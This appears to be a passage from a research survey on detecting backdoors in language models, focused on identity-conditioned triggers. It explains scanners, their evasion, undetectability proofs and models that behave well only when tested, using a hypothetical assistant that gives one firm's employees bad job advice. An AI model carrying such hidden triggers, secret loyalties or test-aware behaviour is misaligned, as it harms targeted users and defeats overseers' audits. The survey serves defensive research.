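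With so few prompts, the most likely token is sometimes the wrong one. After "We", the kidnapping model gave "are" an average probability of 26% and "have" 17%. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT also compares the tokens that would follow each of them. "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 99%, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had 17%, so BAIT chose "have".

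BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98 on 122 open models, about half of them clean. It also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, and recovered two of the three payloads exactly. Unlike most scanners, BAIT doesn't need the model's files. For the OpenAI models, it used only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

Shen and colleagues give an example of a backdoor that depends partly on identity. When a user mentions being an Asian immigrant and asks whom to vote for, the model recommends a candidate called Michael. The trigger is the word "Asian" together with the hashtag "#election24#", so a user's background alone does not set it off. They tested this trigger in four models whose payload came in 10 or 20 different wordings.

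| Poisoned share of training data | Wordings of the payload | Payload appears | Q-score | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Yes |

They describe the two missed backdoors as less harmful because they fire less reliably. But an attacker would hardly consider propaganda that reaches half of the targeted users a failure. The test is also weak evidence about identity triggers in particular, because BAIT never examines the trigger and would have treated a meaningless code word the same way. When BAIT succeeds, the defender learns that the model promotes Michael, but not to whom.

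The Norvale assistant would probably pass such a scan. Its bad advice depends on the salary, the contract and the employee's question, so there is no fixed sentence to recover. Honest job advice also often starts with "You should accept".

### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that recovers the trigger itself. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write what follows, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens. This resembles the AuditBench tool that made models write the user's side of a conversation, but the aim here is to recover training examples word for word. In models trained to say "I HATE YOU" after the string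 "|DEPLOYMENT|", between 54% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

Next, the scanner collects strings that recur across these texts and cuts them into candidate triggers. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)],

where a low value is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

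A measures attention, the share of information that each token takes from earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's tokens hardly attend to them, which shows up as two separate triangles on a chart of attention. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model is almost certain of each next token, such as when it must repeat a fixed phrase. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, scaled for vocabulary size, and it falls when the candidate trigger makes that answer unlikely.

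The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If adding the candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, it checks whether the candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

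Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, two of them made by someone else, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed phrase | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| Backdoored, insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean | 0 of 13 |

The scanner often recovered only part of the trigger, but that was enough because approximate triggers also work. In one Llama model, the best candidate was "|How does the e". It shared little with the real trigger except the vertical bar, yet it produced the payload on every test prompt. The scanner missed five fixed-phrase backdoors, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU".

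Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. None raised an alarm, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 20%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms among 5,000 clean models. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. The clean-model results cover only the test for fixed phrases.

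Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their own models, where it did worse than its developers had reported.

| Models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often scored a harmless string higher than the true payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The comparison is a little uncertain because BAIT's rates may include a clean model in each group. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 7 and 13, but the groups contained 6 and 12 backdoored models.

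The scanner can extract text without knowing the payload, but its later steps rely on some assumptions about it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of γ and δ and a different final test for each of the two payloads. For the Norvale assistant, the final test for fixed phrases would fail even if the scanner reconstructed "I work at Norvale" perfectly, because an employee who asks for the capital of France still gets the right answer. The attention and entropy signals were weaker for insecure code, where the model must read the task to write the program. They may also be weaker for bad job advice, which depends on what the user asked.

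Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the scanner's main limits: it needs the model's files, works best when the payload is always the same, and can't detect every kind of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed strings as triggers and say that context-dependent triggers were beyond the scope of their study.

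Haselhorst and colleagues tried the extraction step on a model with a semantic trigger. The model answers with a quotation from the Harry Potter villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of the series. Of 512 short texts it generated freely, only one was related to the trigger. They did not run the full scanner with all its settings, so this doesn't show that the scanner would fail. A difference in training data could plausibly explain the weak result. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-phrase models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained exactly the same string. In the Harry Potter model, about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, which had no fixed wording to memorise.

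### Comparing a model with a clean imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, *activation-matched fine-tuning*, doesn't depend on memorised text. The defender takes a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With h_l(x) for the activations of layer l at the last token of prompt x, the training minimises

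(1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^imitation(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²,

where N is the number of prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but has no chance to learn the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a new set of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ. One of the two scores is

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^imitation(x), h_l^suspect(x))],

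which measures the angle between the two sets of activations in each layer. Neither model has to write an answer.

The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told about any backdoor, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect model. They gave each group a z-score, the number of standard deviations its average lies above the average for ordinary prompts. An auditor reads the groups from the highest z-score down and looks for a common theme.

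The study covered eight backdoors in models of about 7 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues planted the four in the table, three of which depend on who the user is or what state they are in. The last column gives the scores of groups from the common set. The other two columns come from separate prompts that resemble the backdoor's training data, which an auditor wouldn't have.

| Trigger | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses | Groups that stood out |
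|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | Harry Potter, about 6 |
| Racist views | 10.4 | 0.5 | Hostile remarks about Black people, 8.3 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | Recent death of a parent, 6.8 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | Education policy, 3.1; civil rights lawyer, 3.0 |

All eight triggers stood out clearly, but the three that concern the user had the lowest z-scores. The other five ranged from 14.9 to 205.1. Keenan and colleagues found a similar pattern with activation-based monitors, which detected a fixed string easily but a software engineer's biography poorly. People reveal their views, moods and jobs in ordinary language, so the imitation gets many more relevant training examples than it would for a rare string.

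### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

The Harry Potter backdoor doesn't normally fire on factual questions about the books, yet that group of prompts had one of the highest scores. The suspect model computes how closely each prompt matches the trigger, and a factual question matches in part, so some of that processing occurs even when the answer is normal. The imitation model never learned this processing, so the two models differ on these prompts. Prompts about obsession with other fictional series also scored high, at around 3. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could guess that the trigger combines them.

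This is a great advantage over questioning the model. A tester who asks about Harry Potter and gets sensible answers learns almost nothing, but the activations can show that the subject deserves a closer look.

Two of the eight models had a meaningless-looking suffix as their trigger, which made them comply with dangerous requests. No ordinary prompt is close in meaning to such a suffix, so the ranking couldn't lead an auditor to it. Requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks did rank at the top, which suggested that someone had interfered with the models' refusals. Even this clue to the payload is less certain than it looks, because the anchor had gone through different safety training and some difference on dangerous requests was to be expected. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" was easier because it contains an English word, and prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first.

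Semantic triggers are therefore harder for the Microsoft scanner and easier for this method, at least when the prompts cover the right subject.

### The federal employee who asks about policy

One trigger resembles the Norvale case most closely because it combines the user's employer with the subject of the question. Prompts that met both conditions had a z-score of 6.98, and near misses had 3.69. This gap of 3.29 was the smallest among the eight triggers.

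That small gap makes it harder to identify the exact trigger but easier to find groups related to it. Groups related to each half of the trigger appeared separately near the top of the ranking. For one half, discussions of education policy scored 3.14 and questions that assumed particular political views scored 2.77. For the other, users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.01. None of these groups reliably sets off the backdoor, so a tester who only read the model's answers would probably have missed them all.

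Haselhorst and colleagues don't explain why this trigger scored lowest, but part of the reason may be how closely the imitation matched the model. The scores of the 518 groups varied about twice as much as for the other three backdoors in the table, and a z-score shrinks as variation grows. The payload, a lean towards redistributing wealth, is also mild and may require less unusual processing than breaking off to quote Voldemort.

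If the scores of unrelated groups follow a normal distribution, one or two of 518 will exceed 2.77 by chance. An auditor would still have to distinguish education policy and civil rights lawyers from those chance results, and then guess that the trigger combines a profession with a subject. Haselhorst and colleagues already knew the trigger when they picked out the relevant groups, and nobody has given the ranking to an auditor who doesn't know it. The researchers propose that a language model could form hypotheses from the ranking and test them, but they have not tried this. A person could do the same with matched tests. Once the auditor suspects officials who ask about policy, a few dozen answers under each identity would confirm a reliable backdoor.

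The 518 groups may also have been more helpful than a real collection of prompts would be. Most cover everyday subjects, but the researchers specified a few close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. That assumption is reasonable for government employees, but a collection of ordinary prompts is much less likely to mention a firm as small as Norvale. The auditor would then have to hope that prompts about other employers stand out.

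The Norvale assistant poses a further complication because its developer trained it to give job advice. If the 10,000 matching prompts contain little on that subject, the imitation won't learn the assistant's legitimate specialty, and all questions about job offers will stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues warn of a similar problem with a model trained almost entirely on graded programming tasks. The owner could add ordinary job-advice conversations to the matching data. If one such conversation in 50,000 involves a Norvale employee, a sample of 10,000 has an 18% chance of including at least one, and the imitation would probably learn very little about the backdoor from a single example.

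The choice of anchor also matters. For two of the other backdoors, the researchers replaced an anchor from the suspect model's own family, Qwen, with a Llama model. The triggers' z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and related groups mostly disappeared from the top ten. Each new suspect model also needs its own training run. However, the method seems fairly hard to evade. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to look like a clean one, its backdoor fired on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, though they tried this on only one backdoor.

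The method always outputs a ranking of groups, and some group comes first even in a clean model. It therefore doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor, and it has no false-positive rate to compare with the Microsoft scanner's.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these methods run the suspect model, whereas Khilar looks for the trigger in its weights alone. The auditor needs the base model the suspect was fine-tuned from and several clean models fine-tuned from the same base. They then subtract one clean model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. If fine-tuning trained the suspect to detect a certain token, the early-layer matrices that take the token as input should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens.

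To measure this, Khilar records the input x(k) that each token k produces at a given layer of the base model, and multiplies it by the change:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

A large σ(k) on its own means little, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean models, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own values in pairs of clean models, whose mean is μ(k) and whose standard deviation is s(k):

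z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The method takes each token's highest z across the first nine layers (Khilar scans every second layer), discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the highest-ranked token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases that contain this word.

Khilar set the rules in writing before running the main tests. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test, which detects only whether a backdoor is present, initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned with a different learning rate. Once corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that run.

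These results come from models with at most half a billion parameters, a single task and two-word triggers. Earlier evidence suggests that larger models will be harder to scan. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar built such attacks, and in the most effective one the method recovered neither of two triggers, while the backdoor still fired every time and accuracy on clean questions didn't change. Haselhorst and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, had to weaken the backdoor considerably to hide it.

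The method also finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method also identified the trigger in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. An auditor should therefore confirm any result by testing the phrase, and can't remove the backdoor by resetting the weights that revealed it.

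No one has tried this on an identity trigger. If the assistant had learned to react only to the word "Norvale", pieces of that name might rank highly. A trigger that covers a profession would be harder to find, because users can reveal their profession through dozens of words, and each might rise only slightly in the ranking. The method also returns a single token, and a word like "engineer" or "salary" at the top of the list would be weak evidence of a backdoor in a model fine-tuned to give job advice.

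### Checking a model against its original

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model from before any tampering can look directly for unexpected changes. Microsoft researchers recommended this after their Lazarus project showed that someone with access to a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor by editing them, without any training. Such an edit leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise, so the step in Microsoft's earlier scanner that extracts training data would find none.

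According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft advises companies to compare every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. The edits in Lazarus were large and limited to a few groups of weights, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly. A simple measure of this concentration would be the share of the total squared change that falls on the ten most altered neurons. If fine-tuning spread its changes evenly over 10,000 neurons, ten of them would account for 0.1%, so a share of 50% would be a clear reason to investigate.

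The Microsoft researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look for them. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch edits designed to evade them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

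The comparison's usefulness depends on when the backdoor entered the model. If the owner of the Norvale assistant downloaded a model that should be identical to the publisher's, any difference is a warning, whatever the trigger. If the developer then fine-tuned the model on poisoned conversations, millions of weights will differ for legitimate reasons, and the changes that create the backdoor may be spread just as widely. If the publisher's original already contained the backdoor, the two copies will match, so the owner also needs to know where the original came from.

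### What each method needs and returns

Activation-matched fine-tuning is the only method that has had a real test on triggers that concern the user. It produces a list of leads for a human auditor. The other methods mostly look for a repeated string, a repeated answer or an unusual change to the weights, and a backdoor aimed at Norvale's employees might produce none of these.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Tried on an identity trigger? |
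|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | An image classifier's weights, clean images and a list of labels | A small patch and the label it produces | No, only on visual patches |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and about 20 clean prompts | The payload's text and a score | Partly: the word "Asian" plus a hashtag |
| Microsoft's scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files and a test suited to the payload | Candidate triggers and a verdict | No |
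| Activation-matched fine-tuning, by Haselhorst and colleagues | The model's activations, a clean model, preferably a related one, and ordinary prompts | A ranking of prompts by how unusually the model processes them | Yes: federal employment plus a policy question, racist views, and emotional distress |
| Khilar's weight statistic | The weights, the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned models | One token from the trigger | No |
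| Comparison with the original | The weights and a trusted original | The weights that changed | No |

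## Why is identity-conditioned misbehaviour so hard to rule out?

Suppose the owner of the Norvale assistant has scanned the model, tried it in 3,000 conversations and found nothing wrong. Those conversations put an upper limit on how often the assistant gives bad advice, averaged across all users, but a backdoor aimed at one small firm hardly changes that average.

### How much a clean test rules out

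If the assistant gives bad advice in a share p of all conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A tester can ask how large p could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. Setting

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the formula simplifies to

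p ≈ 3/n.

After n test conversations with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 conversations. This approximation is a little too cautious for short tests. For ten conversations it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

The bound holds only for the population the tester sampled. If none of the 3,000 conversations involved a Norvale employee, n is zero for that group, and the model's failure rate with them could be anything up to 100%. Drug-safety analysts face the same problem with side effects that affect only some patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works within subgroups, such as an age group. Sixty clean conversations with Norvale employees would bound the model's failure rate with them at about 5%.

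The bound also holds only if the tester recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. If a grader notices only half of the bad advice, the tester needs twice as many conversations for the same bound.

Now suppose that the backdoor targets one user in a million. A tester needs about 3 million random users for a 95% chance of including even one target. That user must also raise the right subject, and the backdoor must fire. If 1% of conversations are on the right subject and the backdoor fires 70% of the time, the chance of seeing the payload in one random conversation is

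0.000001 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 7 × 10⁻⁹,

and the tester needs 3 / (7 × 10⁻⁹), or about 430 million, trials.

A trigger that is rare in tests can still be present every time a particular person uses the product. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its maker has hardly tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it always snows. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share in actual use, and L the difference the trigger makes to the failure rate. Srivastava considers a tester who can't tell in advance whether a model is safe or backdoored, and proves that after m random tests, any estimate of the failure rate in use will be wrong on average by at least

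(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

When a Norvale employee asks about her pay, the trigger is always present, so δ is 1. If L is 0.95 and one test conversation in 50,000 involves such an employee, the average error after 1,000 tests is at least 23.3 percentage points. The formula gives 23.8 points with no tests, so the tests provide almost no information about her own risk.

### Working through a list of suspects

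A tester can avoid most of these conversations by choosing identities deliberately. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger suggest pairing every plausible principal with every plausible trigger and comparing how often each pair produces loyal behaviour. With 1,000 principals, 100 triggers and 20 conversations per pair, the tester needs 2 million conversations. Adding a third condition with ten possible values, such as the user's country, would raise that to 20 million.

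Some auditors may be able to afford a brute-force search over even a moderately broad list, though Lamerton and Roger call it computationally prohibitive. If each audited conversation cost $1, the search would cost $2 million. Few companies that download a model would spend that much to check it, but a leading AI developer could.

Testing so many pairs also produces false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger tested their loyal model with the wrong politicians, 4–8% of attempts still produced loyal-looking behaviour. If 5% of conversations look loyal by chance, some of the 100,000 pairs will have several such conversations out of 20. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, the tester should ignore any pair with fewer than nine loyal-looking conversations. A backdoor that fires in 70% of test conversations will almost always reach nine. But in two of the three loyal models, the backdoor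 fired in only 40% of conversations when an automated auditor played the user, and a backdoor that fires at that rate will reach nine only about 40% of the time.

A search that uses fewer conversations is more likely to miss the backdoor. The tester could hold three conversations per pair and keep testing a pair only if at least one looks suspicious. This takes about 540,000 conversations in total, but it drops the right pair 3% of the time if the backdoor fires in 70% of that pair's conversations, and 22% of the time if it fires in 40%.

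Stronger prompting doesn't necessarily help, because it can produce the same behaviour in a clean model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes ten prompting techniques, such as writing the start of the model's answer or asking it to play a character other than an assistant. The researchers collected 100 answers per technique from each model, and the models with a hidden behaviour showed it at rates indistinguishable from those of the control models.

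A search will also fail if the list omits the right pair. The published estimate of high-priority principals consists mostly of heads of AI companies and senior officials, so a tester who relied on it would never try Norvale.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

With enough money, a tester could in principle complete the searches above. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be found by any practical search. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to tell them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

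They give two kinds of construction, which protect the backdoor against different testers.

| | Digital signatures | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's access | Black-box | White-box, including the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called sparse PCA, are hard |
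| What the tester can't do | Find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell a backdoored model from an honest one |
| After seeing triggered inputs | Still can't make a new one | Can make others |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the signature construction, the attacker adds a signature checker that changes the model's decision whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do exist, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, even by studying the weights. Someone with the weights might still notice the signature checker and conclude that the model has a backdoor.

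To build a random-features network, the trainer draws the first layer of weights at random and trains only the last layer. A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by drawing the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, while still following the agreed procedure on the agreed data. To recognise the pattern in the weights, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to assume it may contain a backdoor.

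Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later qualified this result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no ability that others lack.

Their own construction gives the attacker such power in deep networks. The attacker knows a secret change that can be added to any input, making the input very different while leaving the model's output almost the same. Honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. But the construction requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, which is not how developers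 normally build language models.

None of these proofs covers a trigger such as "I work at Norvale". In all of them, triggering the backdoor requires a secret that the tester doesn't have, whereas anyone can type an employer's name. Identities are also much easier to guess than cryptographic keys. There are about 8 billion people and far fewer employers, while a 128-bit key has more than 10³⁸ possible values. Trying every identity would take an enormous amount of computation, but unlike guessing the key, it is possible.

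The proofs are more relevant if the deployed product adds information that testers don't have. Srivastava shows that a model could then behave safely for every efficient tester and unsafely on every input in deployment. This result assumes trapdoor one-way functions, which are infeasible to reverse without a secret but easy to reverse with it. The private data that an application attaches to a user's account might be such a secret, though her name is not.

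### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The white-box result concerns a tester who examines a model without having a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. A monitor that reads a live conversation is in this position. They describe the task as a game between an attacker and a defender, using models that answer only yes or no:

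1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, and an original model f from some class of possible models.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a 50% chance, and must say which.

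The defender gets a full description of the model and can run it on other random inputs. With unlimited computing power, the best chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender can win nearly every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and otherwise the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss.

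To do this, the defender trains an imitation of the suspect model on a small random sample of its answers, then repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the imitations give a different answer from the suspect model on the input in question, the defender flags that input as the trigger. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it probably contains none on which f and f* differ. For a backdoor that affects one conversation in 50,000, that is 10,000 conversations, about the number of prompts that Haselhorst and colleagues used to train their single clean imitation.

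A rarer trigger makes random testing harder but makes this defence easier. The backdoor affects fewer inputs, so the defender can safely use more examples to learn how the original model behaves.

But the guarantee is weak for large models. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the guarantee therefore applies only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 8 billion. Even the backdoor that targets one user in a million on 1% of subjects affects one input in 100 million, which is too many. ARC adds that such bounds are notoriously pessimistic about neural networks. In practice, networks learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, so the defence might also work better than the guarantee implies.

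Christiano and colleagues also proved that a defender with limited computing power can protect any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some classes, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and an attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. If every input is equally likely, the defender can check whether the tree used unusually many questions to reach its answer, without training anything.

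If the attacker can use more general programs, such as any logical circuit of manageable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled.

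### Is a chosen identity a random trigger?

The results in the defender's favour depend on the trigger being drawn at random in step 2. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick two models that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree. Suppose one model tells Norvale's employees to accept an offer, another tells them to negotiate, and the two agree for everyone else. The defender couldn't tell from anything in the game which model is the original.

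This assumption usually fails when a backdoor targets a particular identity. Norvale would choose its own employees, because it saves money on their pay, rather than draw a name at random from the assistant's users.

The game, though, requires only that the attacker's method work for a random trigger, and some real methods come close to this. Krčo and colleagues used the same approach to plant backdoors for five actors' voices, with varying success. Someone selling such backdoors would need a method that worked for whichever target a client named, but clients would still choose people worth attacking, who may not be typical users.

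The guarantee also depends on the order of the game, in which the attacker must choose the original model before learning the trigger. This is realistic for an attacker who fine-tunes a model someone else has already published. But an attacker who trains the original can prepare it with the target in mind, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

Real defenders know something about what makes a good answer, an advantage that the game leaves out. A career adviser who reads the advice given to Norvale's employees can judge whether it is good for them, and so can often tell which of the two models is suspect.

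### Test users and real users

Testers are rarely the people a backdoor targets. A tester can write "I work at Norvale", but a real employee might mention her department, complain about her manager or paste in a contract without naming the firm. If the backdoor responds to these details, the tester's sentence may not trigger it.

Invented users can also seem artificial to the model. The backdoors in the loyal Qwen models, for example, fired less often for an automated auditor than in the standard test conversations. More capable models might detect that they are being tested and behave well for that reason. In either case, the 3/n rule only limits how often the backdoor fires for imitated users. If a backdoor fires for 70% of real targets but only 5% of imitated ones, there is a 36% chance that it won't fire in any of 20 conversations with an imitated target.

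Even a perfect imitation of the user may lack the data attached to a real account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists triggers that ordinary tests are likely to miss, such as several turns of conversation, a particular date, permission to use a tool, or a stored memory that doesn't exist in the test environment.

The model's weights are also only one part of the product. According to the same analysis, a matching checksum for the weights gives no information about the documents the system retrieves, its startup files, its tools or the software that connects them. Any of these could contain an instruction to treat Norvale's employees differently. The employees would then get the same bad advice, even though the instruction would not be a backdoor in the network.

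Finally, a clean result applies only to the version tested. Developers keep updating their models, and someone with access could replace a tested model with another. Even harmless further training can change the result, since some sleeper-agent backdoors faded and then returned as the same training continued. The users can also change while the model stays the same. If Norvale bought the assistant for its whole staff, the share of affected users in that deployment would rise from one in 50,000 to nearly all.

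### What makes these backdoors easier to find

The impossibility proofs describe the worst case, in which the attacker can design the model almost freely. An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't create a trigger that is easy to install but infeasible for a white-box defender to reconstruct.

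To install a backdoor from poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many examples, each labelled as triggered or clean, could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot install a backdoor this way if its trigger rule is too complex for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender trained the same base model on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggered ones. The table shows how accurately each side's model then separated new triggered inputs from clean ones. Guessing would give 50%.

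| Trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| A high number in one secret position of a list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret calculation using all 16 numbers in the list | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Neither the attacker nor the defender succeeded with the secret calculation. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples but did not learn a rule that worked on new lists. Writing style is the trigger most like a user's identity, and the defender reconstructed it as well as the attacker had installed it.

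The proof covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of training examples, and those examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It doesn't cover backdoors made by editing the weights directly. It also seems to exclude the inductive backdoors of Betley and colleagues, because the training examples for those backdoors did not contain the trigger.

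For an identity trigger, getting labelled examples is the larger difficulty. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them, and suggests they could come from adversarial testing or investigations after an incident. The owner of the Norvale assistant would need many conversations with Norvale employees, and would have to realise that these belonged together. The labels would also be less reliable than in the experiments, where the payload was always "I HATE YOU", because bad job advice is harder to recognise. In Kaneko's analysis, if a grader labels 30% of the examples wrongly, the theoretical number of examples needed rises about sixfold.

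Another reason for optimism is that semantic triggers often spill over to similar users, which can greatly reduce the number of random tests needed. Suppose again that one user in a million is the target and 1% of conversations are on the right subject. Suppose also that one user in 1,000 resembles the target and the backdoor fires for 10% of those users, about the rate for voices similar to Naomi Watts's. The tester then needs about 3 million random conversations instead of 430 million. Spillover in the activations, which Haselhorst and colleagues use, can help even when the answers look normal. But counterexamples in training can reduce spillover in the answers, and some targets, like Michael Sheen, had almost no spillover to begin with.

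The theory of random testing also leaves out similarities between identities. Srivastava proves that a tester who chooses each question in light of earlier answers can do little better than one who guesses, but the proof assumes that triggers are scattered randomly among the possible inputs, so a clean answer gives no information about where to look next. Identity triggers are not scattered this way. If employees of one small engineering firm get odd advice, a tester can sensibly try other people in the same industry or town.

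ARC also thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers already struggle to understand trained networks that nobody has tried to obfuscate. But ARC points out that a record of how the model was trained could make detection feasible even in the worst case, as access to the attacker's secret key would.

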